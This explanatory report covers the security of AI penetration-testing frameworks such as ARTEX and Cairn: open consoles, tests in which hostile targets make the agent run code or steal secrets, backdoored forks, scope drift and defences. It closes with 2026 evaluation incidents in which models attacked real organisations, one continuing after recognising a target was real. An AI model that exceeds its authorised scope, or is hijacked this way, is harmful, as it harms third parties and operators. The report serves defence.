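The Cairn panels may be open because the framework has no login to switch on. For *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the developer slabb (2026) read Cairn's source code and ran a copy with the attack functions off. The developer concluded that Cairn ships without authentication, and could read the whole shared board.

Cairn's own documentation is consistent with slabb's account that the console has no login, but doesn't confirm it. The *Cairn* page from June 2026 and a later copy from August both explain how to start the server and where to enter the model's API keys. Neither includes a step for creating an account or a password, warns the operator to keep the console off the public internet, or states that there is no login. The account from slabb is better evidence because it is based on the code itself. An operator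 can still add external protection, and some of the panels that NorForge found had it.

Other projects made different choices:

- **HackerAI**, an AI assistant for penetration testing, lists an outside authentication service among the accounts an operator must have before installing it. HackerAI therefore makes user management part of the ordinary set-up.
- **Hephaestus** runs from the command line, and its operator can control it entirely through the messaging service Telegram, according to Cisco Talos. It needs no web page for a stranger to find, but whoever controls the Telegram account presumably controls the agent.
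- **PraisonAI**, a general-purpose agent framework, had the opposite default. AuthorityGate (2026) describes a version whose identity check approved everyone when authentication was off, and whose server accepted connections from the whole network. A developer trying it on a laptop would have noticed nothing wrong.

An operator can't tell from the published counts of PentAGI, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI consoles whether those frameworks require a password by default. The safest course is to check the installed version, especially if it is a fork, because its publisher could have changed the login.

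Even a sensible default can fail after installation. OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, trusted any connection that appeared to come from its own computer, on the assumption that only the owner could make one. According to HackingPassion, this failed because many people ran a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and forwards them, on the same computer as the agent. Every request the proxy forwarded looked local, so OpenClaw could treat a stranger as the owner.

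Other operators don't realise that their installation is public. The security company Intruder found agent-building platforms online without authentication whose users clearly thought they were internal. A console without a login may be invisible to outsiders when it runs on a laptop behind a home router, but the same installation on a rented server can be public from the moment it starts.

### How many consoles are reachable?

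A *reachable* console responds when someone on the internet enters its address, perhaps only with a login page. An *open* console also shows the operator's data or controls without requiring a login. News reports about "exposed" consoles often don't distinguish between the two, and most published counts are of reachable consoles.

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Number | What it covers | Login needed? |
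|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge | October | More than 20 | Cairn panels, likely malicious | No |
| Censys | 3–4 November | 1,465 | Hosts with an ARTEX console | Not stated |
| Censys, without two groups of identical servers | 3–4 November | About 815 | Distinct-looking ARTEX deployments | Not stated |
| Hunt.io | November | About 1,300 | ARTEX consoles | Not stated |
| FBI, citing Censys | 13 November | More than 1,600 | ARTEX consoles | Not stated |
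| Talos | 13 November | More than 700 | PentAGI instances | Not stated |
| Swiss NCSC | 24 November | Almost double October's number | Agents "such as" ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI | Not stated |

In *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), Censys, a company that continually scans the internet, reported 1,465 hosts. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) explains the lower figure of 815. About 650 of the hosts were in two blocks of identically configured servers, which Censys's researchers took as a sign that someone was installing ARTEX from a template, so these hosts should not be counted as 650 separate operators. The 1,465 figure is the better measure of how many consoles a scan could find, and 815 is closer to the number of separate installations. Neither figure counts operators, since one operator can run several installations that look different.

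The totals also depend on the search method. Hunt.io, which tracks attackers' servers, found about 1,300 consoles when it searched by web page features but only 19 when it searched by encryption certificates. Alum treats all the ARTEX numbers as minimums because some operators had renamed or translated the console. The number of consoles used by criminals could still be lower, because some of the hosts probably belong to authorised testers and others could be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

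Greig reports that the FBI took its figure from Censys, so it isn't confirmation from a second source. The figure is at least 9% higher than the number Lake published eight days earlier, perhaps because Censys counted again or counted differently. The FBI adds that the true number of installations is probably much higher, since a scan can't find those behind firewalls or on private networks.

Talos also searched Censys's database, but for a different framework. Adding its count of 700 to the ARTEX total could count some servers twice, because Talos often found other tools on the servers that ran ARTEX.

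The Swiss NCSC reports a near doubling but gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 50 to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000. It also names only two of the frameworks it counted. The trend suggests that more people are running these tools on public servers, but it can't be checked against Censys's figures or combined with them.

These totals don't show how many ARTEX or PentAGI consoles a stranger could use. TechCrunch reported that more than 800 ARTEX deployments were reachable without a password. According to Alum, Censys had claimed only that the consoles were unnecessarily public. Censys described no default passwords and no way to bypass a login.

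The available evidence on what share of reachable consoles are open comes from other software. HackingPassion reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a researcher at the security firm Dvuln, found more than 1,800 reachable OpenClaw panels. Eight were completely open, under half of one per cent, and 47 had working authentication. The rest fell in between. These proportions can't be applied to ARTEX, which is a different program with different users, but they show that a count of reachable consoles can be far higher than a count of open ones.

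A login page gives little protection if its authentication is weak. The security firm Defion found hundreds of agent dashboards on the internet, some public and some with authentication. One had only a four-digit PIN, so a program could quickly try all 10,000 combinations unless the dashboard limited the number of attempts.

### How to close a console

The most effective measure is to restrict the console to connections from the computer it runs on. Internet scanners then can't find it, and strangers can't reach it even if the framework has no login. An operator elsewhere can still use the console through an encrypted tunnel to the server. If the console runs in a Docker container, the operator has to specify the local address when publishing its port (the numbered entry point to a program), because Docker by default makes published ports available on all of the computer's network addresses.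 Restricting the console to local connections doesn't keep out other programs on the same machine, which may include the agent's own tools.

Authentication protects the console if someone does reach it. The Swiss NCSC recommends multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or passkeys for every internal resource accessible from the internet. Personal accounts are better than one shared password because they let the framework record who gave each order. Without that record, if the agent attacked the wrong system, the firm might be unable to tell whether a colleague or an intruder gave the order.

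For a framework like Cairn, the operator would need to add a login separately, for example with a reverse proxy that requires one before forwarding any request. The login has to cover the programming interface as well as the visible page, because other programs can read and write Cairn's shared board through that interface. A password on the page would achieve little if anyone could still use the interface.

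A team that works from several places can put the console on a private network that only members' devices can join. The Swiss agency also suggests an allow list, which admits only specified addresses. Either measure avoids exposing a weak password or a newly discovered flaw in the login page to the entire internet. An attacker who has taken over a team member's computer could still reach the console, so it still needs a login.

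Operators should also keep secrets out of task text. The criminal who typed a server login into a Cairn task exposed it to everyone who could read the panel. A tester can name the account in the task and supply the password separately. Someone who reads the task list then learns what the agent is doing but can't log in as the client's user. This also keeps the password out of the task text that the framework sends to the model's provider.

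Testers can also use code names for clients, which are easy to add. One of the panels in NorForge's investigation had project labels that didn't identify the targets. Code names offer limited protection, since the agent still records network addresses and may record passwords it discovers. The client should change those passwords as soon as the tester reports them.

When the test is over, the operator should save the evidence that the contract requires, then delete the console and its data and cancel the keys and test accounts. Otherwise, a forgotten server could keep exposing weaknesses that the client takes months to fix. Removing the containers may not delete all the data. Cairn's recommended set-up stores project data in an ordinary folder on the host computer, where it remains after the containers are gone, and a rented server may also have backups.

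Organisations can look for consoles that somebody forgot to remove. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from RSOC, a University of Texas security centre, advises institutions to scan their own addresses for AI tools and developer software missing from their inventories, and says the results often surprise them. SANS's *SEC536* summarises guidance on reducing exposure from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also starts with finding exposed systems. The guidance followed attacks on more than 100 US water systems and isn't specific to AI.

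A misconfigured console works normally for its owner, so it is worth checking from outside the network. Before giving the agent a target, a team member can try opening the console's address on a phone with Wi-Fi switched off. If the console is meant to be local or on a private network, nothing should load, not even a login page. The team should repeat the check after any change to the proxy, the firewall or the containers.

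If the console was open, the operator should block the page and also stop the agents, because workers may otherwise continue their current tasks unseen. The operator should then preserve the logs, cancel every key and password that the console displayed, and look for tasks or hints that nobody on the team wrote. The client needs to know promptly, even without proof that anyone visited, so that it can fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and watch for intruders using them.

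## Can a target or a tampered copy turn the agent against its operator?

Strangers can still reach the agent when the console is closed, because the agent reads material they wrote. On 28 November 2026, two security teams separately published tests in which a system under attack got ARTEX to run hostile code on the operator's side. A copy of a framework can also be hostile from the start if its publisher has added malicious code.

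### Why security agents are especially exposed

A prompt injection is indirect when its instructions arrive in content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a tool result (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*). Developers train models to ignore instructions in untrusted content, but this learned tendency can fail.

A penetration-testing agent can't treat requests to run programs as suspicious by default, the way an email-sorting agent can, because its normal work includes following up leaked passwords, opening unfamiliar files and running code to see whether an attack works. It already has a command line and hacking tools, so an attacker only has to influence how it uses them.

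These agents readily interact with whatever a target plants for them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud, where Tracebit had placed canaries, which are decoy credentials or resources that raise an alert when touched. ARTEX touched at least one in every run, and in most runs it did so within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries, and touching one doesn't mean the operator has lost control of the agent. But an agent that reliably finds harmless decoys will probably also find dangerous material that a target has planted.

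A client has little reason to attack its own tester, but other people can often put content on the client's systems. Customers write reviews and support tickets, suppliers provide scripts that run on the client's pages, and an intruder may already be inside the network. The agent may also accidentally move onto a system that belongs to someone else.

The client may have planted deceptive text to mislead criminals' AI agents, and this text will also mislead an authorised agent. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests in which such text cut the success of AI attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. If the client doesn't tell the tester about the text, the agent may find nothing and the client may wrongly conclude that its systems are secure.

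Researchers knew about prompt injection well before ARTEX existed. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that the injected instructions could arrive through web pages and other retrieved content. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues proposed using it as a defence, with decoy services that mislead or take over an attacking agent.

The makers of CAI then tested their own product. *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (Mayoral Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that a hostile web server could take over a CAI agent through its replies and potentially gain access to the operator's system. The paper compared the problem to cross-site scripting, which web developers have spent decades trying to eliminate. CAI's makers added several layers of protection to the framework.

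### The two ARTEX tests

In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) of the Danish security consultancy Baldur Security planted misleading content on the company's website and then set ARTEX to attack the site. NebuSec, a San Francisco AI security company, built seven decoy services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. The details of NebuSec's work below come from *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026).

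| | Baldur Security | NebuSec |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX version | Not stated | 0.3.15, with default settings |
| Model | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 |
| Trials | One documented run | 36 runs on six decoys, then 8 on a seventh |
| Outcome | The agent refused at first, then ran the target's code | The agent ran the target's code in 33 of 36 runs, then in 8 of 8 |
| In the same container | The console program, its data and its signing key | The console's signing key, the operator's model API key and database credentials |

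In Baldur's test, the model at first recognised the planted content as a possible trap and refused to run the code. After more misleading responses from the target, it ran the code anyway, which gave Joensen a command line inside the ARTEX container. From there he could read the operator's secrets or shut down the console. He could also use the signing key to forge a login and take control of the console without a password.

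One run proves that such a takeover is possible but can't show how often it would work. Joensen also revised his approach after the first refusal, so the test is a poor measure of the model's average resistance. The revision is realistic, though, because a hostile target can also change its replies until something works.

NebuSec's tests give a better idea of reliability. Its researchers made three runs per model on each of the first six decoys, with a fresh container every time. They counted a run as a success only if four separate pieces of their code ran in the container, so a brief connection from the agent wasn't enough. Most successes took less than three minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

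The successful decoys all worked without prompt injection. According to David, some exploited a flaw in a standard tool or used files that run code when a program opens them normally. Others offered working credentials through a helper program, which the agent flagged as risky but ran anyway because the credentials were real.

NebuSec also tried direct prompt injection by planting eight instructions. The agent downloaded seven and obeyed none. Eight trials can't establish that the agent is safe from such attacks. If each instruction had a one-in-five chance of working, all eight would fail about 17% of the time. Baldur's test, which used a different model, shows that a target can sometimes overcome a refusal.

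The 33 successes are 92% of runs, but hostile targets in general could succeed against ARTEX more or less often, because NebuSec chose the six situations and designed the seventh after studying the first 36 runs. It also gave the two models different tasks, so its results can't show which one is safer.

Neither team broke out of the container onto the host computer, but they had little need to because the most valuable secrets were inside the container. In NebuSec's tests, all the workers and the console's software ran in one container as root, the account with full administrator rights, and could connect to any outside address. The Hacker News reports that Baldur did not confirm whether its command line had root access.

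A third team, Café Security Research, reached a similar conclusion from the source code alone. It found that ARTEX skips its engine's approval step for every agent. An operator who relied on SouthStone Publications' description of ARTEX's human approvals could therefore wrongly expect the agent to pause for approval. The only way to be sure is to give the agent a harmless action that should need approval and see whether it waits.

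### One client's data in another client's test

Peyton Kennedy of the software-security company Endor Labs found that a malicious website could hijack a worker agent in BaaRai ARTEX through indirect prompt injection and make it run commands. A hostile target can use this flaw to harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The flaw affects version 0.7.0 and earlier, according to Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing*.

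In Kennedy's demonstration, the hijacked worker recovered a test password from another client's scan records. It also left malicious code that ran during a later, unrelated scan. The attacker needed no ARTEX account and only had to wait for an operator to start testing the website. Kennedy used no real credentials and did not enter another client's systems.

A firm might use the same installation of an agent to test a small online shop on Monday and a hospital on Tuesday. If an intruder has planted hostile content on the shop's website, the agent could on Monday expose any hospital records the firm has already entered. It could also leave behind code that runs during Tuesday's test, even if the hospital's own website is harmless. The hospital would have no way to detect the original problem, because it began on another client's system.

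The advisory, GHSA-9fqx-7xv3-gj58, rates the flaw at 8.2 out of 10 in the default Docker installation and 9.6 where workers share the ARTEX server's permissions. Kennedy demonstrated that an attacker could steal the test password and leave code that survived into a later scan. The most serious scenario, in which the attacker could also reach the server's signing key, is based on a reading of the code, not a live test.

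BaaRai released a fix in version 0.7.1 on 1 December, one day after receiving the report. The fix doesn't remove malicious files that are already in place, so Ransomfeed advises operators, besides updating, to preserve the evidence and rebuild any worker environment that may have been compromised. They should also replace any credentials that the scans may have exposed.

When Ransomfeed published its summary on 2 December, the flaw had no number in CVE, the main public catalogue of software weaknesses. An operator who checked only that catalogue for flaws in the framework would have missed it.

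A different flaw, which does have a CVE number, is easy to confuse with this one. OffSeq's *ARTEX from 0.6.0 before 0.7.0 contains an IP pinning bypass* (2026) describes how requests sent through a proxy could bypass a control that ties a connection to a specific network address. OffSeq lists a severity of 9.3 and had no evidence of attacks using the flaw by 6 December. Version 0.7.0 fixes it but still contains the flaw Kennedy found, so an operator needs at least 0.7.1 to avoid both.

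It is unclear how BaaRai's version relates to the original. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, while BaaRai was still releasing updates in December. BaaRai's version numbers are higher than the 0.3.15 that NebuSec tested, which suggests that its code developed from that version, but the publisher of a fork can choose any number. The numbers also don't establish whether BaaRai and Autumn-27 are connected.

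Other copies may contain the same flaw under a different version number. An operator running one should assume it is vulnerable unless its publisher can identify the change that fixes the flaw.

### Tampered copies and unofficial forks

Someone who distributes a tampered framework only has to persuade the operator to install it, while an attack from a hostile target works only if the agent visits the target and then makes a mistake. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reported on 29 November that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access.

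Operators typically give a new installation a model API key, then the client's addresses and perhaps some passwords. A backdoor could expose all of these before the agent contacts a target. It could also go unnoticed while the framework produced good results.

Such a change is easy to hide in a container image, which is a ready-built package of the program and everything it needs to run. The image can contain code that isn't in the public source, so an operator could read all of the source, find nothing wrong and still download a tampered copy. Security software may not help either, because it often flags legitimate hacking tools, and testers get used to dismissing the alarms.

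One reported backdoor isn't enough to show how common tampering is, but the number of people who may be relying on unofficial copies has grown. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes 8,427 exposed consoles, counted by network address. About 90% first appeared after the original was taken down from GitHub.

Some of those operators may have saved the original before its withdrawal, and one installation can appear at several addresses over time. But newcomers had to choose between copies published by strangers, and could have ended up with a well-maintained fork, an abandoned one or the one with the backdoor.

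An abandoned fork is a risk even if nobody has tampered with it. Its publisher may never learn about a flaw such as the one Kennedy found, or may not fix it. BaaRai's quick response shows that some publishers maintain their versions, although fixing a flaw promptly doesn't prove that the rest of the code is trustworthy.

### How far each defence helps

No single defence covers hostile instructions, hostile files and tampered software.

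| Defence | Against injected instructions | Against files or programs that run hostile code | Against a tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | Removes some | Little help | None |
| A second model as checker | Catches some | Helps if it can recognise the danger in advance | None, if the copy has disabled it |
| A stronger model | Probably resists more | Helps only where the model can see the danger | None |
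| Verified downloads | None | None | Detects changes, given a trustworthy original |
| Pinned versions | None | None | Prevents an unnoticed switch to a later, malicious release |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage, if the framework can't change them |

A filter removes text that resembles an instruction before the model reads it. This suits an agent that summarises documents better than one that looks for weaknesses, because attack code and error messages are full of such text. A strict filter would remove evidence the tester needs, and a loose one would miss any injected instruction that resembled ordinary technical output. Filtering also wouldn't have stopped NebuSec's successful decoys, which were dangerous because of what the files did when the agent handled them.

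A second model can review each command before the framework runs it. It has some advantage if it is given only the command and the scope, without the misleading exchange that led to the command. In Baldur's test, the first model's initial judgment was correct, and a fresh reviewer might have reached it again. But the reviewer could also approve a routine-looking command because it isn't shown what the target has put in the file the command will open.

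Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If a checker blocks nine out of ten hostile commands and a target gets ten independent attempts, at least one command gets through about 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a target that learns from each refusal may succeed more often. After a clear sign of manipulation, the checker should stop the task and alert a person instead of letting the agent try again.

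Stronger models will probably recognise more traps, and both of the models NebuSec used resisted its direct instructions. But models don't always avoid a risk they recognise, as the decoys with real credentials showed. If the fault is in a trusted tool, even a very capable model may have no warning.

### Checking where the software came from

Operators can check a download by comparing its checksum, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, with the expected one. The expected checksum has to come from a trustworthy source. If a stranger offers both a copy of ARTEX and its checksum, a match shows only that the download arrived intact, because the stranger could have calculated the checksum after adding a backdoor.

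This is harder for a withdrawn project, because its developer may no longer publish anything to compare against. An operator who saved the original can compare a fork with it and review only the differences. The operator should then build the container image from the reviewed code, since a ready-made image could contain something else. But this review covers only the fork publisher's changes, and the original may have had serious flaws too, as NebuSec found.

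Unlike a checksum, a signed provenance record documents where a package came from and how it was built, but it can't guarantee that the contents are safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised release of a programming tool that had valid provenance. The release collected cloud credentials from the computers that installed it and spread copies of itself through several public package registries. Agent frameworks depend on many outside packages, so a trustworthy framework could bring in a compromised one.

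Pinning means installing one exact version of each component. For a container image, the operator should pin the digest, a value calculated from the image's contents, because a publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a different image. Pinning prevents a malicious update from arriving unnoticed during a test. But it also keeps old flaws in place, so an operator who had pinned BaaRai ARTEX at 0.7.0 would have kept running the vulnerable version after the fix came out.

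A sensible compromise is to keep versions fixed during a test and review security notices before the next one. If a serious notice appears during the test, the operator should pause the agents, check the new version and decide whether to continue. Add-ons and connected tools need the same treatment as the framework, because the agent may run them with the same permissions.

### Why limits matter more than detection

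A person who receives an alert has little chance of stopping a takeover that takes 27 seconds, or even three minutes. Cutting the connection afterwards doesn't recover a password the attacker has already copied. An attacker can't take a password from a worker that never had access to it, even if nobody notices the attack.

The BaaRai flaw has a severity score of 9.6 when workers share the server's permissions and 8.2 when they don't, although the prompt injection is the same in both cases. The lower score is still high partly because separating the workers from the server did not separate the clients from one another. Ransomfeed therefore recommends isolating each client's ARTEX instance.

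David recommends running each task in a disposable sandbox with no secrets inside and restricted network access. Discarding the sandbox would also have removed the code that Kennedy left for a later scan, as long as shared files carried nothing hostile into the next task.

Egress control can stop a hijacked worker from sending data to an unrelated server, but the hostile system may be the target itself, and blocking traffic to the target would end the test. Limiting what the worker can read is therefore at least as important as limiting where it can connect.

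Sandboxes have flaws too. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a weakness in Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating AI agents, that let an add-on the developer had approved once send the developer's real API keys to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixes it. Using API keys that have low spending limits and expire quickly reduces the loss if a sandbox fails.

A worker that tests a client's internal network must be able to reach that network, and it may hold a working account there. Isolation can protect the operator and other clients from a hijacked worker, but it can't protect the systems the worker is already allowed to use. To protect those, the client depends on narrow permissions and on somebody noticing if the agent starts behaving strangely.

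Detection also helps the operator clean up. Good logs show what the worker read and which commands it ran, so the operator can tell which passwords to replace and which clients to warn. The operator should store the logs where the worker can't alter them. Without reliable logs, the operator has to assume that the attacker saw everything in the container, which in NebuSec's tests included the keys to the whole installation.

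## How is an agent authorised and kept within its scope?

An agent can exceed the owner's permission by accident, even if no one deliberately misleads it. The operator therefore needs precise written permission and controls that keep the agent within it.

### What the owner has to agree in writing

Testers call the written agreement the rules of engagement. It lists the systems they may attack and those they must leave alone, the permitted dates and hours, the forbidden actions, and the people to contact if something breaks. NIST, the US standards agency, included a template in its 2008 guide to security testing, which assumes the testers are human.

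Most of these terms suit an agent too. Hanstock, a barrister who founded the law firm Deeptech Legal, argues that contracts have dealt with most of the risks for three decades, but testers now have to provide the safeguards differently. A good human tester uses a lot of unwritten judgement. The table below adapts Hanstock's examples and adds the problem of ownership.

| Situation | What an experienced tester does | What an agent's operator has to provide |
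|---|---|---|
| The agent has proved a weakness | Stops there | A coded rule that ends the task at that point |
| The target slows down under load | Eases off | Rate limits, and conditions that stop the run automatically |
| The test is over | Remembers which accounts and files to remove | Logs that let someone else reconstruct every change |
| A link leads to another company's system | Notices, and asks the client | A check on who owns each new system before the agent tests it |

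The client should also agree explicitly that an agent will choose some of the actions, and should know which companies' models will read its data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises clients to make sure that the main contract and the insurance policies cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions, which older policies may not mention.

Hanstock also warns that an attacker could impersonate the tester's agent and break in under cover of an authorised test. The rules of engagement should therefore list the addresses the test traffic will come from and name a person who can confirm by phone whether a particular action was the tester's.

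### Who else may have to consent

A client can authorise tests only on systems it controls. A small online shop may share a hosting company's server with other sites, take payments through a second company and answer customers through a third company's chat service. Heavy scanning could slow the other sites, and the shop can't authorise tests on the payment or chat services. Large cloud providers publish rules on which tests their customers may run without asking. For other suppliers, the client needs to get consent or exclude the system from the test.

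Some commercial services make customers prove that they control a target. Amazon Web Services accepts a special entry in the domain's DNS records or a response from the website as proof. Proof for a domain also covers its subdomains, so a customer who verifies example.com can test billing.example.com. The proof shows that the customer controls the domain name, but someone else may own the computer behind a subdomain.

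### Access beyond the permission

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Permission for part of a system doesn't extend to the rest. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an employee's authority to view the customer accounts assigned to her did not cover other accounts of the same kind.

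Parliament wrote the Act with human decisions in mind. Hanstock considers it unsettled whether a client's permission to a testing firm covers actions that the firm's agent chose for itself, and no reported UK case deals with the point. Firms have begun to add contract terms stating that the permission covers such actions, but no court has ruled on these terms. A contract between a firm and its client also can't bind a third party whose system the agent touched. The Act requires knowledge, which may protect an operator whose agent strays without warning, but probably not one who saw an alert and let the agent carry on.

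A planned British reform would offer little help. In May 2026 the government announced a legal defence for security researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, from the accounts of people briefed on it, that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they identified a weakness. The government had not addressed whether an AI system's work could qualify. Testers with a client's consent don't normally need such a defence, but they might if their agent reached a stranger's server. It would not cover them if the agent then exploited a weakness there.

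The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a bad purpose isn't enough. The wording of the scope therefore matters. If the client permits tests of a server but excludes its customer database, an agent that reads the database may have exceeded its authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop an affected company from suing.

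### Guidance written for autonomous testing

The most detailed guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used advice on software security. Its *APTS* page introduces a standard for autonomous penetration-testing platforms, including those that organisations build for themselves. The standard has 173 requirements in three tiers. The 72 in the lowest tier are meant to ensure that the platform stays within scope, that people can stop it immediately and that it keeps an audit trail.

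The standard is at version 0.1.0, and OWASP has no certification body for it. Makers can assess their own products, so a client told that a framework conforms should ask who assessed it and see the evidence. For now, the standard is more useful as a checklist for operators setting up an open-source framework.

CREST, which accredits security-testing firms, surveyed its members and found that 47% of organisations use AI for reports and 44% for scanning, but only 9% use autonomous agents for testing. It has since proposed nine principles, including accountability, validation and control of data, as a starting point for standards, and it invites firms to sign a public charter on responsible use. These commitments concern the firm more than the software, so they could help a client choose a supplier, but they don't specify which connections an operator should block.

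A separate draft called APAS covers how far a client can rely on the results. Developed in alignment with the Cloud Security Alliance, it would have each autonomous system declare what it did, under what conditions and with what evidence. APAS is still a draft and describes OWASP's standard as an early-stage one, so for now the contract has to settle most of these matters.

### How scope drifts

A scope can become outdated between the client signing it and the agent running. Companies often forget to delete old domain records, and the addresses in them may now belong to other companies' servers. Joensen found that a tool like ARTEX is very likely to encounter such a record if the operator gives it a wildcard, an entry that covers every name under a domain.

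Scope can also drift in these ways:

- **Redirects.** A page on the client's site sends the agent to a supplier's site, and the agent continues its tests there.
- **Similar names.** The agent finds a company whose name resembles the client's and reasons that it must be a subsidiary.
- **Reused addresses.** The client gives up a rented cloud server, and the provider assigns the same address to a new customer.
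- **Time.** The client permits tests until midnight, but the agent's server is set to another time zone.
- **Repeated tests.** The operator reuses last quarter's scope after the client has sold a website or moved it.

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* covers most of these cases, with rules for wildcards, redirects, time zones and regular rechecks of the scope. For a short test, the operator can reduce the risk considerably by replacing wildcards with a list of hostnames and looking up the owner of each address on the morning of the test. If the agent later finds a new hostname, it can record it and leave it alone until the client confirms ownership.

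### Prompt, framework or network?

Operators can set the limits of a test in the text the model reads, in a check the framework runs before each action, or in network rules outside the framework.

| Failure | Scope in the prompt | Check by the framework | Network rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know that a system is off limits | Usually prevents it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The agent forgets the limit or talks itself out of it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, if every action passes through the check | Stops it |
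| A hostile target takes over the worker | Doesn't stop it | May fail if the worker can change or avoid the check | Stops connections to other addresses |
| The agent does something forbidden to a permitted system | May prevent it | Stops it, if the check recognises the action | Doesn't stop it |
| A listed address now belongs to someone else | May prevent it, if the agent notices | Stops it only if the check looks up the owner | Doesn't stop it |

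Writing the scope in the prompt takes almost no effort, and it is the only one of these controls that lets the operator explain the client's intentions. The operator can write that the test concerns the shop's order system and that the agent should report anything unexpected. But the model can misread or ignore the text. OWASP's *Safety Controls* guide describes putting the list of permitted actions in the prompt and treating that as enforcement as a common mistake.

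A framework check examines each action the agent proposes. XBOW's *Scope configuration* page describes a product in which the operator can label a domain as open to attack or as visit-only, meaning the agent may load it but not attack it. The product blocks any domain with neither label, even one that is needed. By default, only the target domain is open to attack, while its subdomains and any third-party sites are visit-only. This makes the agent less likely to attack a stranger's system because of a forgotten subdomain. The visit-only label is useful because a shop may not load properly without its payment or login service, and blocking those services completely may end the test early with few findings.

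The *validate_action* tool checks whether a proposed action has a permitted target, uses a permitted technique and falls within the agreed hours. Under the tool's instructions, the agent should call it before every significant action. If the agent doesn't, the action would go ahead unchecked unless another part of the system enforced the same limits. It is safer for the framework to run the check itself whenever the model proposes an action.

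Even then, a general command line can defeat the check. OWASP points out that if a tool accepts arbitrary commands, the list of permitted actions no longer limits what the model can run. Most frameworks in this field give their agents such a tool. The framework can detect that the agent is about to run a script, but not necessarily which addresses the script will contact.

A network rule applies whatever the script contains, provided the agent cannot change the rule. OWASP considers a list of permitted destinations the most important part of containing an agent. Its suggested timetable lets operators add this containment at any point within their first three engagements. Adding it before the first would be more sensible, because the first client faces the same risk as the third.

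Network filters can't guarantee that an agent stays in scope, although the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance describes them as making it "impossible" for the AI to leave it. A filter can't distinguish between reading a record on a permitted server and deleting it. Several companies' sites may also share one address. And once an agent controls a machine inside the client's network, it can make that machine contact others through connections that never pass the operator's filter. The client would have to block those connections with its own firewalls.

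A live test therefore needs all three kinds of limit. The operator should also check that they match, since a site the client removed from the written scope may still be on the network's list.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during its cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, the most capable available. None of the cases involved a user of ARTEX, PentAGI or another open-source tool, and the evaluators had switched off some or all of the usual safeguards in at least the Anthropic and AISI tests. But someone running an open-source framework also gives a capable model a difficult goal, attack tools and a network connection.

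| Evaluator | How the agents reached outside systems | What happened | What might have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw | Gained access to systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A second barrier beyond the first |
| Anthropic | Used a connection that the evaluators had left open by mistake | Gained access to systems of three organisations | A check of the network before the test |
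| AISI | Used internet access that the evaluators had allowed | Took 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations | A short list of permitted sites, and live monitoring |

News reports sometimes blurred these differences. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models didn't need to break out of the test environment because the environment already had an open internet connection, but Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that they "broke out". The distinction matters to operators because better isolation software would not have helped if nobody had turned off the connection.

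#### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest run dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

The models were playing capture-the-flag. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

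In one scenario, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, the model had concluded that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

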